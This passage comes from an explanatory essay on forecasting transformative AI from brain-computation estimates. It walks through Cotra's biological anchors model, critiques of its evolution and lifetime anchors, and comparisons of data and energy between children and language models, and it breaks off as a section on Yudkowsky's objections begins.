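In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024), Iris van Rooij and colleagues make the more radical claim that learning to behave like a human from examples is intractable. They imagine an engineer who can collect as many examples of human behaviour as she likes, each pairing a situation with a suitable response. From these she must find a program of limited length that responds suitably more often than chance would. They argue that the time needed grows so quickly with the complexity of the situations that no realistic amount of computing power would be enough. Their proof relies on the standard assumption in complexity theory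 that certain notoriously hard problems have no fast solution.

Michael Guerzhoy replied in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that Achieving AGI Using Machine Learning is Intractable* (2024) that the proof makes an unjustified assumption about how the situations and responses are distributed. An engineer needs a method that can learn human behaviour, not every conceivable pattern of behaviour, and human behaviour may have a great deal of structure that makes it easier to learn. Finding the best possible school timetable is also intractable in general, but schools produce usable timetables every year.

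Guerzhoy argues that repairing the proof would require a precise definition of "human-like" and an account of the biases of particular learning systems, meaning the kinds of pattern they learn most easily. Children also pose a problem for the original argument, because they learn human behaviour from limited experience. Its defenders could answer that evolution gave children a head start, but engineers can also give a machine a head start through its design. The proof would then have to show that no feasible head start is enough. The current argument therefore doesn't show that human-level AI is out of reach. Even a successful version would concern the computation needed to find the program and would not change estimates of the computation needed to run it.

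### Networks that predict brain activity

Comparing brains with computers would look much less arbitrary if artificial networks worked like parts of the brain. Vision is the best-studied case. Brain-Score, a benchmark that Martin Schrimpf and colleagues introduced in 2018, ranks image-recognition networks partly by how well they predict activity in the visual system of monkeys. Researchers show the same pictures to a monkey and a network, fit a formula that predicts the activity of the monkey's neurons from that of the network's units, and test the formula on new pictures. In the original results, networks that classified images better also tended to predict neural activity better, although the relationship weakened among the most accurate networks.

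Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues dispute what such scores mean in *Deep Problems with Neural Network Models of Human Vision* (2023). In ordinary photographs, an object's shape and its texture usually go together, so a network that relies on texture might predict the activity of neurons that respond to shape. They want researchers to vary one feature at a time, as psychologists do, and argue that the networks explain very few findings from such experiments. Tal Golan and colleagues replied that neural networks are a language for expressing hypotheses about the brain, so the failure of current networks doesn't rule out better ones.

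Bowers and colleagues seem right that prediction alone can't show a shared mechanism. A flexible enough fit can connect two systems that work quite differently, as the walking sphinx illustrates. This weakens any estimate that scales up from a network the way Moravec scaled up from the retina. In 2020, Carlsmith estimated that image networks could explain at least 7% of the activity in the primary visual cortex, and he thought the figure might be much higher in other regions. But he was unsure whether it makes sense to say that a network does some percentage of the visual cortex's work. He compared this to asking what fraction of a horse's legs a wheelbarrow automates.

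A forecast of what machines will be able to do doesn't require networks to resemble the brain. A network that recognises objects as reliably as people do has matched them at that task, even if it relies on different features and makes different mistakes.

### What this means for dates

If the critics are right that no figure in FLOP/s describes the brain, forecasters can no longer argue that human-level AI must be close because computers have become as fast as the brain. Sceptics rely on the same comparison when they argue that it must be far away because a synapse does the work of thousands of parameters, so their argument fails too. A machine may do a task differently from the brain, as it does when it multiplies two numbers, and the brain's method would then be a poor guide to what the machine needs.

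Carlsmith's more modest claim survives most of these objections, but it supports much weaker conclusions than people tend to draw from it. If new experiments convinced everyone that a faithful model of the brain needs 1e21 FLOP/s instead of 1e15, the amount of compute we could be confident is enough would rise a millionfold, but the smallest amount that could work would not change. A convincing case for 1e13 FLOP/s would make hardware less likely to be the obstacle, but we would still lack the right program.

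A high estimate of the brain's computation could still be evidence for a later date if the brain uses that computation efficiently. Paul Christiano told Carlsmith that he expects the brain to be close to maximally efficient at some tasks that use most of its resources. If he is right, machines will need roughly as much computation as the brain for those tasks, however cleverly people design them. Carlsmith did not investigate this. Anyone who uses the brain as a guide to what the first human-level systems will need, as Cotra does, has to give a reason of this kind why engineers' systems will need about as much computation as the brain that evolution produced.

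## How does the biological anchors model turn a brain estimate into a date?

Cotra's reason comes from engineering. Christiano had briefly compared human inventions with their natural counterparts, and the inventions tended to consume 10 to 1,000 times as much energy. If AI follows this pattern, the first systems to do a brain's work will need more computation than the brain does, though not astronomically more. In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, Cotra (2020) takes 1e15 FLOP/s as her central estimate for the brain and assumes that a transformative system would need about ten times as much. (TAI stands for transformative AI.)

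Cotra then estimates how much compute it would take to train such a system with the methods of 2020, and works out when somebody could afford that much.

The system Cotra has in mind is a single model that, run in many copies, would make the world economy grow about ten times as fast, or roughly 30% a year instead of 3%. In practice, many specialised systems might together have this effect, but she uses one big model as a stand-in because it resembles how companies already build AI and its cost is easier to estimate. In a 2022 summary of her report, the research organisation Epoch AI calls the resulting date a "soft upper bound", since training one enormous model is an unusually brute-force way to produce such growth.

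### The condition for affordability

The whole model comes down to one equation:

R ÷ A(t) = S(t) × C(t)

- R is the training compute, in FLOP, that a transformative model would need with the algorithms of 2020, or with ones that researchers could devise in a further two to five years of trying.
- A(t) is the factor by which algorithmic progress has reduced that requirement by year t.
- S(t) is the most that anyone would spend on computing for a single training run in year t, in dollars.
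- C(t) is the number of FLOP that a dollar buys in year t.

An AI model becomes affordable in the first year when the largest budget can buy at least as much computation as the model requires.

Cotra gives R a probability distribution that covers more than fifteen orders of magnitude. For the other three quantities she makes a single best guess for each year, although her guess for A(t) differs between anchors. The probability that transformative AI is affordable by a given year is the share of the distribution for R that lies below the product of A(t), S(t) and C(t) for that year. If the product is 1e33 FLOP and a third of the distribution lies below that, the probability is one in three.

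### From brain size to training compute

Most of Cotra's work went into R. For the neural network anchors, which carry most of the weight, she breaks it into a few factors:

R = F × H × D, where D = K × P^α

F is the computation the model performs per subjective second. A subjective second is the time the model takes to process as much data as a person does in one second. People read three or four words per second, so a language model's subjective second is the time it takes to process three or four words. Using this unit prevents differences in speed from distorting the comparison with the brain. A model that uses a thousand times the brain's FLOP/s but also reads a thousand times as fast performs the same computation per subjective second as a brain.

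P is the number of parameters, and D is the number of data points, or tries, that the model needs in training. K and α come from a scaling rule that Cotra based on theory and on measurements of existing networks. With her central values, D is 1,700 × P^0.8. Because the exponent is below one, doubling the parameters raises the number of tries by only about 74%. H is the horizon length, roughly how much experience the model needs before anyone can tell whether a small change made it better or worse. Multiplying H by D gives the total experience in subjective seconds, and multiplying that by F gives total FLOP.

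Cotra tries the formula on a modest goal, a model that learns an unfamiliar video game as quickly as a person does. She guesses that it would have to be bigger than a bee's brain but could be smaller than a mouse's, with 1e11 FLOP per subjective second and 3e9 parameters. People take hours to learn a new game well, so she sets the horizon at one hour, or 3,600 seconds. The scaling rule gives about 6.5e10 tries. Multiplying the FLOP per second, the horizon and the number of tries gives about 2e25 FLOP, which would have cost around $200 million in 2020, so she found it unsurprising that nobody had built such a model. (Her printed calculation uses 1e11 as the number of parameters, but her answer is correct for 3e9.)

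For a transformative model, F is 1e16. To convert this into a number of parameters, Cotra starts with existing networks, which typically perform 1 to 100 FLOP per parameter each time they process an input. She thinks a model working at human speed would process 0.1 to 10 inputs per second, because speech runs at about 2.5 words per second, human reaction times are 0.1 to 0.25 seconds, and each synapse in the brain handles a spike roughly 0.1 to 2 times per second. These ranges imply between 1e13 and 1e17 parameters. For simplicity, she divides F by about 30, which gives 3e14 parameters, slightly fewer than the number of synapses in a human brain and well over a thousand times as many as GPT-3 has.

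The scaling rule then gives about 6.5e14 tries, or roughly two per parameter. Training would take about 6.5e30 FLOP if each try lasted one subjective second, and about 2e38 FLOP if each lasted a subjective year.

### Horizon length

Cotra calls horizon length her biggest source of uncertainty. She considers everything from one second to several years plausible, and she divides the range "somewhat arbitrarily" into three bands, each covering a factor of 1,000:

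- short, from 1 second to about 17 minutes, with a median of 32 seconds;
- medium, from 17 minutes to about 1.7 weeks, with a median of 8.8 hours;
- long, from 1.7 weeks to about 32 years, with a median of about a year.

(Her text starts the long band at 8.8 hours, but this must be a slip, since the median would then be about two months.)

Some useful work clearly has a short horizon. For example, a model that judges whether a sentence is true can be scored as soon as it answers. Cotra expected short-horizon training to be enough for customer service, routine coding and repetitive factory work, among other jobs. She argued in three steps that it might not be enough for transformative work.

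She first argued that such a model would have to learn new skills about as efficiently as people do, because it would keep having to work in areas that its training data did not cover. She then observed that the standard training procedure was very inefficient. Professional players of the strategy game StarCraft practise for a few years, while DeepMind's AlphaStar trained on the equivalent of 400,000 years of play. GPT-3 had trained on about 3,000 years' worth of reading and was still much less useful than a person in nearly every job that involves language. Since researchers had not improved the procedure dramatically in decades, she expected them to use it to find a model with its own, better way of learning, an approach called meta-learning.

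The third step is to estimate how long that search takes. Evolution probably gave animals their ability to learn by selecting among them over many generations, each lasting months or years. Telling which of two models learns better might also take months or years of experience. Cotra calls this a naive default, and that caution seems right, because a researcher can test a model at any time, while an animal's genes get their feedback from survival and reproduction.

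She gives several reasons of her own why the horizon might be much shorter. Human feedback can substitute for distant results, just as parents can praise a child for doing homework without waiting to see how the child's career turns out. A long decision, such as whether to sell a company, may break down into short steps of reasoning that a model can learn separately. And a model may do well enough without mastering the long-term part of a task. She says a game of Dota, another strategy game, usually takes about 20 minutes, but OpenAI's program learned to play it very well with a horizon of about two minutes, because its fast tactics made up for mediocre strategy.

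Most real tasks mix skills with different horizons, and the average horizon depends heavily on the mix. In one of Cotra's examples, a fixed share of the training data goes to skills with the shortest horizon, the same share of what is left goes to skills with the next shortest, and so on, from one second to a billion seconds. The average horizon is 15 minutes if the share is 80% and 4.4 years if it is 20%. Nobody knew in 2020 which was nearer the truth, and Cotra found that much of the disagreement about dates among the people she talked to came from different intuitions about this. Karnofsky reports that the technical reviewers found it the most contentious part of her analysis.

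### The genome anchor and the full list

The genome anchor keeps the brain's FLOP/s and the long horizon but uses far fewer parameters. The human genome holds about 750 megabytes of information, and Cotra assumes one parameter per byte, or 7.5e8 parameters. The idea is that evolution searched through compact sets of instructions for growing a brain, rather than through all possible brains, and researchers might do the same. A model with fewer parameters needs far fewer tries, so the median requirement is about 3e33 FLOP even though each try lasts from one to 32 years.

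Cotra doubts that researchers could quickly design a network like this, because each parameter would have to take part in millions of operations at every step rather than 1 to 100. She finds it more plausible that an ordinary network would need long-horizon experience for only a small part of what it learns, and that the genome could indicate how small that part is. But the video game example counts against both readings. If the number of tries depended on the size of a genome, training that model would have cost less than $3 million, and somebody would probably have done it.

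The remaining two anchors take their totals directly from biology instead of using the formula. One uses the computation a brain performs while growing up, and the other uses the computation performed by all nervous systems over evolutionary history.

| Anchor | Quantity taken from biology | Median requirement (FLOP) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | one brain's computation from birth to age 32, raised about a thousandfold | 1e28 | 5% |
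| Neural network, short horizon | brain FLOP/s | 1e31 | 20% |
| Genome | brain FLOP/s and bytes in the genome | 3e33 | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | brain FLOP/s | 3e34 | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | brain FLOP/s | 1e38 | 15% |
| Evolution | computation in all nervous systems since the first neurons | 1e41 | 10% |
| None of these | – | more than the evolution anchor | 10% |

The medians for the neural network anchors are 2 to 20 times lower than the product of the central values above. Cotra multiplied whole probability distributions, and the median of the result need not equal the product of the central values.

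Epoch AI's table is slightly different, with medians of 1e32 for the short horizon and 1e37 for the long one. The two sources may be rounding the same figures in opposite directions. The horizon grows by a factor of 1,000 from each band to the next, and dividing and multiplying 3e34 by 1,000 gives 3e31 and 3e37, halfway between the two accounts. Epoch AI also swaps two of the weights, giving 15% to the short horizon and 20% to the long. The discrepancy is larger for the evolution anchor, which some sources put at 1e45 FLOP. Cotra's report has 1e41, the product of 1e16 seconds and 1e25 FLOP/s. The mistake would change her dates only slightly, because the anchor has a tenth of the weight and is mostly out of reach this century.

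Before combining the anchors, Cotra removed the compute requirements that experience seemed to have ruled out. AlphaStar had used about 1e23 FLOP at a cost of around $1 million. If that much computation could produce a transformative model, some company would presumably have made one, so she set the probability of any requirement below 1e23 FLOP to zero. She also reduced the probabilities between 1e23 and 1e27 FLOP, with smaller reductions towards the top of the range. This removed about 30% of the lifetime anchor's distribution and about 10% of the short-horizon anchor's, and she accounted for this when choosing the weight for each anchor.

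Cotra set the weights by judgement. She thought there was an 80% chance that the long-horizon requirement or a smaller one would be enough with 2020 methods. She could see how someone might put this chance at a third, but not much lower. Nearly all the probability she gives to transformative AI arriving this century depends on that judgement, because few of the larger requirements become affordable before 2100. She also gives a 10% chance that no anchor is high enough, and assumes that in that case transformative AI does not arrive this century, so her model cannot give a probability above 90%.

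### From a requirement to a year

Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* collects Cotra's forecasts of how much computation will be available to train a model, and Epoch AI describes where those forecasts came from.

The model assumes that spending on the largest training run reaches $1 billion in 2025 and then doubles every two years until 2040. After that, spending grows more slowly until it reaches 1% of the largest national economy, which grows by 3% a year. Cotra chose the 1% ceiling by looking at earlier megaprojects such as the Manhattan Project. The model assumes that a dollar bought about 1e17 FLOP in 2020, a figure she admits was optimistic at the time. The price of computation halves every 2.5 years and levels off once it has fallen a millionfold. Algorithmic progress halves the amount of computation required every 2 to 3.5 years, up to a limit, with both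 the rate and the limit depending on the anchor.

The medium-horizon anchor is a good one to follow through to a date, because it has the largest weight and lies near the middle of the combined distribution. Suppose that R is its median, 3e34 FLOP, and that algorithmic progress halves the requirement every 2.5 years from 2020. Let spending keep doubling every two years until it reaches the ceiling, and take the American economy, about $21 trillion in 2020, as the largest. The result is a simplified version of Cotra's calculation:

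| Year | FLOP needed | FLOP per dollar | Cost of training | Largest budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 7.5e33 | 4e17 | $19,000 trillion | $1 billion |
| 2035 | 4.7e32 | 6.4e18 | $73 trillion | $32 billion |
| 2040 | 1.2e32 | 2.6e19 | $4.6 trillion | $180 billion |
| 2045 | 2.9e31 | 1.0e20 | $290 billion | $440 billion |

In 2044 the training run would still cost about $500 billion and the budget would be about $430 billion, so the first affordable year is 2045.

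Every 2.5 years, the model needs half as many FLOP and each FLOP costs half as much, so the cost falls by a factor of four. Because the cost falls so fast, large errors in R move the date relatively little. Under the same assumptions, the short-horizon median of 1e31 FLOP becomes affordable in 2035 and the long-horizon median of 1e38 in 2059, so a ten-million-fold difference in the requirement moves the date by 24 years.

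The date is more sensitive to the assumed trends. If algorithmic progress halves the requirement every 2 years, the medium-horizon model becomes affordable in about 2042. If halving takes 3.5 years, the date is 2049. If it takes 2.5 years but progress stops after a hundredfold gain, the date is 2052.

### The forecast

Cotra's full calculation does this for the entire distribution. Epoch AI reports a probability of about 8% by 2030, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100. The curve reaches 10% in 2031 and 50% in 2052, and it never reaches 90%. Cotra gave her own median as 2050, a round number chosen to avoid suggesting too much precision.

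The other quoted figures are compatible with these. In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, Cotra (2022) recalls her result as a probability of roughly 15% by 2036 and a median of about 2050. Karnofsky gives rougher figures, with a median of about 2055.

The curve gives the chance that the computation is affordable, and transformative AI could come before or after that point. Cotra expected the curve to be too high for the first years, because unforeseen obstacles such as regulation could delay a project that has enough computing power. She expected it to be too low for the later decades, because by then researchers would probably have found routes that don't depend on scaling up the methods of 2020. According to Karnofsky, by later decades she meant those more than 50 years away, and she thought the forecast was probably most useful between these two periods.

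Changing the model's assumptions about spending and hardware can shift its date by decades, even if the biological assumptions stay the same. Hadshar kept Cotra's distribution for R but replaced several of her other inputs with forecasts from superforecasters, people with unusually good records in forecasting contests, who took part in a 2022 tournament. They expected computing prices to halve every 4.1 years and spending to double only every 8.4 years. With their numbers, the median moves from about 2050 to about 2090. Slower growth in spending accounts for more of the difference than any other input.

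### Which inputs did Cotra research?

Cotra had better evidence for some of these inputs than for others. The brain estimate draws on a long, separate investigation by Carlsmith. Theory and experiments both support the scaling rule, although she applies it to networks over a thousand times larger than any that existed at the time. She examined horizon length in detail, but she had to rely on arguments because nobody had a way to measure the horizon of a transformative task.

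Other numbers are closer to guesses. She raised the lifetime anchor a thousandfold "somewhat arbitrarily", and she spent less time on the evolution anchor than on any other. She considered her hardware price forecasts, especially those for years after 2040, the least robust numbers in the report. In her post *Draft report on AI timelines*, she warned that she had concentrated on the structure and had not pinned down many of the inputs well.

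Algorithmic progress probably deserved more attention than it got. Hadshar reports that Cotra said she had spent very little time on it, yet A(t) affects the date as much as the price of hardware does. *AI and Efficiency*, her main evidence, found that image-recognition algorithms had become 44 times more efficient since 2012, doubling about every year. She assumed a much slower rate because she expected general abilities to be harder to improve than performance on one narrow task, but she did not explain how she chose the size of the adjustment.

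## Is training a network comparable to evolution or to a childhood?

Two of the anchors in Cotra's report are based directly on natural processes that resemble training. One is the couple of decades a child's brain spends learning from experience, and the other is the evolution that produced a brain able to learn. A transformative model should need about 1e24 FLOP if training a network is like a childhood, and about 1e41 if it is like evolution. Google used more than 1e24 FLOP on a single language model in 2022, but 1e41 is probably out of anyone's reach this century.

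### Where the two totals come from

For the lifetime figure, Cotra assumes that a person reaches peak productivity at about 32, after roughly a billion seconds (1e9), and that the brain performs 1e15 FLOP/s throughout. Multiplying the seconds by the rate gives 1e24 FLOP, only ten times what DeepMind used to train AlphaStar.

Cotra raised this estimate a thousandfold because she doubted that engineers could match a child's efficiency. GPT-3 and AlphaStar had needed many lifetimes of experience. Babies may also be born with useful expectations, such as about faces or the edges of objects, that a network has to learn. And in Christiano's comparison of inventions with their natural counterparts, the inventions took 1,000 to 100,000 times as much energy to manufacture. The gap was smaller for the energy used in operation, but Cotra thought manufacturing was the closer analogy to training.

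Even the raised figure seemed too low to her, partly because companies could already afford much of the range around it and had not produced a transformative model. The figure also implied that AI might multiply the world's growth rate tenfold without an intermediate stage.

For evolution, she multiplies the time since the first neurons by the computation that all animals performed per second. Neurons appeared around 600 million years ago, or very roughly 1e16 seconds. Most animals since then have been tiny, so she uses the nematode, a small worm, as the average ancestor. About 1e21 nematodes are alive at once, and she assumes that each performs 10,000 FLOP/s. Together they perform 1e25 FLOP/s, or 1e41 FLOP over the whole period. Today's seven or eight billion people perform nearly as much computation per second as the worms, but humans have been numerous for only a tiny fraction of that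 time.

### How firm is the evolution figure?

Ahuja and Schmidt collected the main objections in *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report* (2023). Several critics point out that the total of 1e41 FLOP includes the computation done by brains but not the computation needed to simulate the world in which they evolved. Nuño Sempere suggested two programs as rough guides to the missing amount, Minecraft, which needs about 5e11 FLOP/s, and a simulation of the atmosphere, which needs about 4e13. Running even the atmosphere simulation for the whole period adds only 4e29 FLOP, which is trivial compared with the total.

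But that total includes only one simulated world, shared by 1e21 worms. If simulating each worm's surroundings took more computation than the 10,000 FLOP/s for its nervous system, which seems likely, the environment would account for most of the total. The pseudonymous blogger Meandering Moose proposed simulating every atom, which would take 1e60 FLOP. Ahuja and Schmidt reply that many of those atoms surely had nothing to do with intelligence.

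Another objection is that we may have been lucky. Only a species that evolved intelligence can ask how hard it was to evolve, so we can't infer from our existence how many planets went through the same process without producing intelligence. The forecaster Ege Erdil estimated that this could raise the requirement by up to a factor of a million. He also gave a reason to ignore this adjustment. The abilities that matter seem to have appeared within the last 10 million years, while the last improbable step in the model he used would have come about 300 million years ago.

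Other considerations would lower the figure. Cotra notes that the number of animals depended on how many an environment could support, and that someone designing an efficient search would choose fewer. Survival was also a very noisy test of an animal's brain. She left out these reductions partly to make up for computation she had not counted, such as any that took place before there were neurons.

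Erdil tried to bound the total using energy instead of counting animals. The Earth receives about 4e24 joules from the sun each year, and physics sets a minimum energy for erasing one bit. After allowing for waste, he arrived at 1e45 FLOP. Ahuja and Schmidt replaced the physical minimum with the efficiency of a person, assuming that a joule of sunlight has on average powered less computing than a joule in a human body. They report upper bounds of 2e40 FLOP based on the energy in a person's food and 6e40 FLOP based on the energy the brain uses.

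These bounds are hard to reproduce. A brain that runs on 20 watts and performs 1e15 FLOP/s gets 5e13 FLOP per joule. At that rate, a billion years of sunlight would yield 2e47 FLOP, about three million times the published figure. The food-based bound is too low by a similar factor, so the calculation presumably includes a further deduction, perhaps for sunlight that never feeds an animal. Without that deduction, the energy argument caps the total at two million times Cotra's, which hardly narrows the range.

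### Models have outgrown a lifetime

The lifetime figure is easier to test, because companies have now passed it. Epoch AI estimates that training Google's PaLM (2022) took about 2.5e24 FLOP, or two and a half lifetimes. Its estimates are about 2e25 FLOP (20 lifetimes) for OpenAI's GPT-4 and 5e26 FLOP (500 lifetimes) for xAI's Grok 4, released in 2025. None of the three could do everything an educated adult can, so the original 1e24 FLOP was not enough with the methods these companies used. Cotra's raised figure of 1e27 FLOP is still above all three.

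Many people conclude, probably rightly, that networks learn less efficiently than brains. But a multiple of 20 or 500 doesn't measure the difference very well, because the two learned different things. GPT-4 could write in dozens of languages and answer questions on law, medicine and programming, which no 32-year-old can do. Some of the extra computation went toward learning that wider range of skills.

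The brain estimate may also be too low. GPT-4's training computation would equal one lifetime of brain computation if the brain performed 2e16 FLOP/s, and Grok 4's would if the brain performed 5e17. Kurzweil's 1999 estimate of the brain's speed was also 2e16 calculations per second. But a higher brain estimate can't explain why models need so many more examples than children do, since we can count examples without knowing the brain's FLOP/s.

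Others say the comparison is wrong because a child starts with a brain that evolution has already shaped, while a network starts with random numbers. On this view, training has to do some of evolution's work as well as the child's, so it is not surprising that it takes more than one lifetime.

### The case for a single lifetime

Steven Byrnes (2021), in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, argues that engineers will do evolution's part themselves. In his preferred analogy, the human genome corresponds to the code that programmers write, growing up to running that code to train a model, and an adult to the trained model. Pope, in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, also calls evolution a bad analogy for training, and on that basis rejects the prediction that AI abilities will increase suddenly, as human abilities did.

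Byrnes's main argument is that automated search is better suited to building image classifiers than to building learning algorithms. Programmers use it to build an image classifier because each run of the classifier takes little computation, so it can be run millions of times, and because it is far too complicated to write by hand. A learning algorithm may take weeks to run on a supercomputer, which makes testing millions of variants impractical, but it works by fairly simple principles that a person can understand. People invented every well-known learning algorithm, just as they designed aeroplanes. Byrnes admits that GPT-3 developed a limited ability to learn from its prompt without anyone programming it, but he doubts that this kind of learning is enough for AGI.

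In *Brain-inspired AGI and the "lifetime anchor"* (2021), he works out what would follow if human intelligence had a "secret sauce", a learning algorithm quite different from today's networks and one that researchers will eventually understand. He says he doesn't exactly believe these assumptions. If they hold, he sees a more than 25% chance that training a transformative model would cost less than $10 million, and a similar chance that industry would build one within ten years of understanding the algorithm.

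Under these assumptions, two of Cotra's objections are fairly easy to answer. Companies had not exploited the low-compute route because nobody knew the algorithm, and the amount of data that existing networks need is weak evidence about how much a different method would need. Byrnes also thinks Cotra's thousandfold increase counts the same inefficiency twice. Carlsmith's 1e15 FLOP/s is already an estimate of what a computer would need to imitate neurons, and imitating neurons is a wasteful way to run an algorithm once you understand it. For example, one line of code containing a sine function could replace thirty neurons wired in a ring to produce a rhythm.

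The charge of double counting holds only if researchers find the brain's algorithm. Carlsmith's figure covers the computation needed to run a brain, so a forecaster who expects engineers to use a worse way of learning can reasonably add something for it. Cotra and Byrnes are mostly answering different questions, because she asked how much computation training would take with the methods of 2020, while he asked about a method nobody has yet. GPT-4 was not trained with that method, so the 20 lifetimes of computation it took don't count against him. But he can't say when anyone will find the algorithm, so his argument gives no date.

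### Counting words

The gap in data is much larger than the gap in computation. In the BabyLM challenge, a yearly contest that began in 2023, researchers train language models on no more than 100 million words, roughly what a child has heard by age 13. Meta trained Llama 3 in 2024 on about 15 trillion tokens, the words and pieces of words that a model processes, and Alibaba trained Qwen3 in 2025 on about 36 trillion. At three-quarters of a word per token, that is about 11 trillion and 27 trillion words, or 110,000 and 270,000 times what the child has heard. Even someone who read day and night for 32 years would get through only about 3.5 billion words.

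The BabyLM results suggest that a network can learn grammar from far less text. In 2023, the winning models beat others that had trained on trillions of words. The tests mostly measured grammar and language understanding, for instance by checking whether a model gave "the cats sleep" a higher probability than "the cats sleeps". They did not test whether the model knew what a 13-year-old knows. Many teams also tried training their models on easy text before hard text, as adults do with children, but it mostly didn't help.

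The 2024 contest drew 31 submissions. The winner combined two standard ways of training, predicting the next word and filling in missing ones. The organisers found that models trained with more computation tended to do better, even though the amount of text was fixed. Several successful models had been trained on the same text many times, and in 2025 the organisers limited training to ten passes through the text.

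That result may partly explain why people seem to need less data than language models, since people do far more computation per word. At 1e15 FLOP/s, a child's brain performs about 4e23 FLOP in 13 years, or 4e15 for each of the 100 million words the child hears. The largest Llama 3 model was trained on far more words but used only about 3e12 FLOP per word, less than a thousandth as much. Most of the child's computation, however, is for things other than language.

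Carl Shulman, who has written widely on AI and its economics, has offered a related explanation, which Byrnes reports in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023). In 2022, DeepMind found that training a language model to a given standard takes the least compute with about 20 tokens of data per parameter. If the brain's 1e14 synapses were parameters, it would need 2e15 tokens, and hearing them at three per second would take about 20 million years. Lifetimes are far too short for that, so evolution may have produced a brain that is very large for the amount of data it learns from. Byrnes sees some truth in this but doubts that it is the main reason, because he thinks the brain stores much less than its synapse count suggests and learns by different rules.

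### Counting what a child sees

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, replied in 2024 that counting words is the wrong way to compare a child with a language model. He calculated that a four-year-old has been awake for 16,000 hours and has taken in about 50 times as much data through the eyes as the biggest language models get from text. He later changed several of the numbers.

| Version | Text for a large model | Sight by age four | Ratio |
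|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 1e13 tokens at 2 bytes each: 2e13 bytes | 2 million nerve fibres at 10 bytes per second each: 1.2e15 bytes | 58 |
| Later | 3e13 tokens at 3 bytes each: 9e13 bytes | 2 million nerve fibres at 1 byte per second each: 1.2e14 bytes | 1.3 |

The arithmetic is right in both versions, but the advantage has nearly disappeared. Most of the change comes from the assumed rate per nerve fibre, and the lower value has better support. Kristin Koch and colleagues estimated in 2006 that a human retina sends the brain about 10 million bits per second. Divided among a million fibres, that is a little over one byte per second each.

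Raw bytes are also a poor measure of how much there is to learn. Each extra second of looking at a wall adds almost no new information, while a page of text can summarize a century of events. Children born blind miss nearly all the visual data LeCun counts and still learn to speak and reason. His calculation is more persuasive for skills that people don't learn by reading, such as pouring water or climbing stairs.

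In 2024, Wai Keen Vong and colleagues tested a small part of the idea. They trained a network on 61 hours of video from a camera worn by one child between the ages of six months and two years, along with transcripts of what people said around him. Given a word and four pictures, the network chose the right picture about 62% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. So a generic network can learn to connect some words to objects from a small fraction of one child's experience, though this is much easier than learning to hold a conversation.

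### Neither evolution nor childhood?

Several well-known researchers now say that pretraining, the long first phase in which a model learns to predict text, has no exact counterpart in nature. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, said in February 2026 that it falls somewhere between evolution and a person's own learning. People get many of their starting assumptions from evolution, while a language model begins as random weights. If he is right, needing trillions of words is weaker evidence that models learn inefficiently, because their training must also supply some of what a baby inherits.

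Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher, has called pretraining a "crappy evolution". He pointed out in October 2025 that a zebra can run within minutes of its birth, which it cannot have learned by practising. A model gets its starting point by imitating what people have written, so Karpathy compares it to a ghost rather than an animal.

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward), argued in September 2025 that animals learn by acting and seeing what happens, and that nothing in nature learns by being shown the right output again and again. He sees this as a reason to think language models are the wrong starting point, while Karpathy sees imitation as a practical substitute for an evolutionary search that nobody could run.

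The size of the genome limits how much Amodei's explanation can account for. At LeCun's later figure of 3 bytes per token, Llama 3's training text takes up at least 45 terabytes, about 60,000 times the genome's 750 megabytes. Evolution therefore can't have given babies anything like the contents of that text. It could have given them a good way of learning and a few useful expectations, which is closer to Byrnes's view. Those might still greatly reduce the number of examples babies need, but researchers might also be able to write them down.

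### Food and electricity

Learning can also be compared by how much energy it takes. In February 2026, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, answered complaints about AI's electricity use by saying that training a person also takes a lot of energy, because it requires about 20 years of life and all the food eaten in that time. He also counted the evolution of the roughly 100 billion people who have ever lived.

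If only a childhood is counted, training GPT-4 took far more energy than raising a person. A person uses about 100 watts, or 17.5 megawatt-hours over 20 years. If the chips that trained GPT-4 managed about 2e11 FLOP per joule, a reasonable guess for their generation once cooling and other overheads are included, its 2e25 FLOP of training took about 28,000 megawatt-hours, enough to raise 1,600 people. Adding 100 billion earlier human lives at 17.5 megawatt-hours each reverses the result, with humanity using about 60 million times more energy than GPT-4's training. The answer therefore depends almost entirely on whether evolution is counted. If it is, critics can reasonably ask that part of it be counted for the model too, since people wrote everything it learned from.

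A company can also copy a trained model at almost no cost, while every new engineer has to grow up and learn from scratch. GPT-4's training would have matched the human figure if its copies had done the work of 1,600 adults.

Altman considered it fairer to compare the energy a person and a model each need to answer a question once trained, and he thought AI had probably caught up. He had written in 2025 that an average ChatGPT query uses 0.34 watt-hours, which would run a 20-watt brain for about a minute. His claim is therefore plausible for questions that take a person longer than a minute, provided the model answers them correctly. The average query is a poor guide to tasks on which a model works for hours.

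### Which comparisons can anyone test?

The data comparison is the easiest to test, because researchers can give a network roughly the data a child gets and test both on the same questions. BabyLM does this for text. A proper test would also need sight, sound and some way of acting, and far more data than Vong's 61 hours of recordings, which amount to less than half a percent of a four-year-old's waking life. If a plain network trained on a full record of one childhood matched a five-year-old, it would be hard to argue that learning needs a long evolutionary head start. We would learn less from a failure, since a better algorithm might still succeed with the same recordings.

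Companies know how many FLOP they use to train a network, but the figure for a human lifetime depends on an estimate of the brain's FLOP/s. Byrnes predicts that a lifetime's computation is enough, which is easier to check. He will be right if somebody uses 1e24 FLOP or less to train a system that can do an adult's intellectual work. If nobody does, that won't refute his prediction, because he can say that the right algorithm hasn't been found yet.

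Researchers can compare a crude version of evolution with ordinary training on a small problem. Tim Salimans and colleagues at OpenAI did so in 2017 with Atari games. Their method made random changes to a network's parameters and moved towards the changes that scored well. It needed 3 to 10 times as much game play as a standard method to reach similar scores, which is a surprisingly small difference. But the researchers had designed the network themselves and searched only for its parameters, so the experiment leaves out the hardest part of what evolution did.

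## Why did critics say that the brain cannot date human-level AI?

The disputes over evolution and childhood are about which biological quantity a forecaster should use. But in his dialogue of December 2021, Yudkowsky argues that no biological estimate can date human-level AI, and that combining several such estimates or admitting to more uncertainty doesn't help. Karnofsky, who then led Open Philanthropy, replied the same month, and the blogger Scott Alexander (2022) reviewed the exchange the following February.

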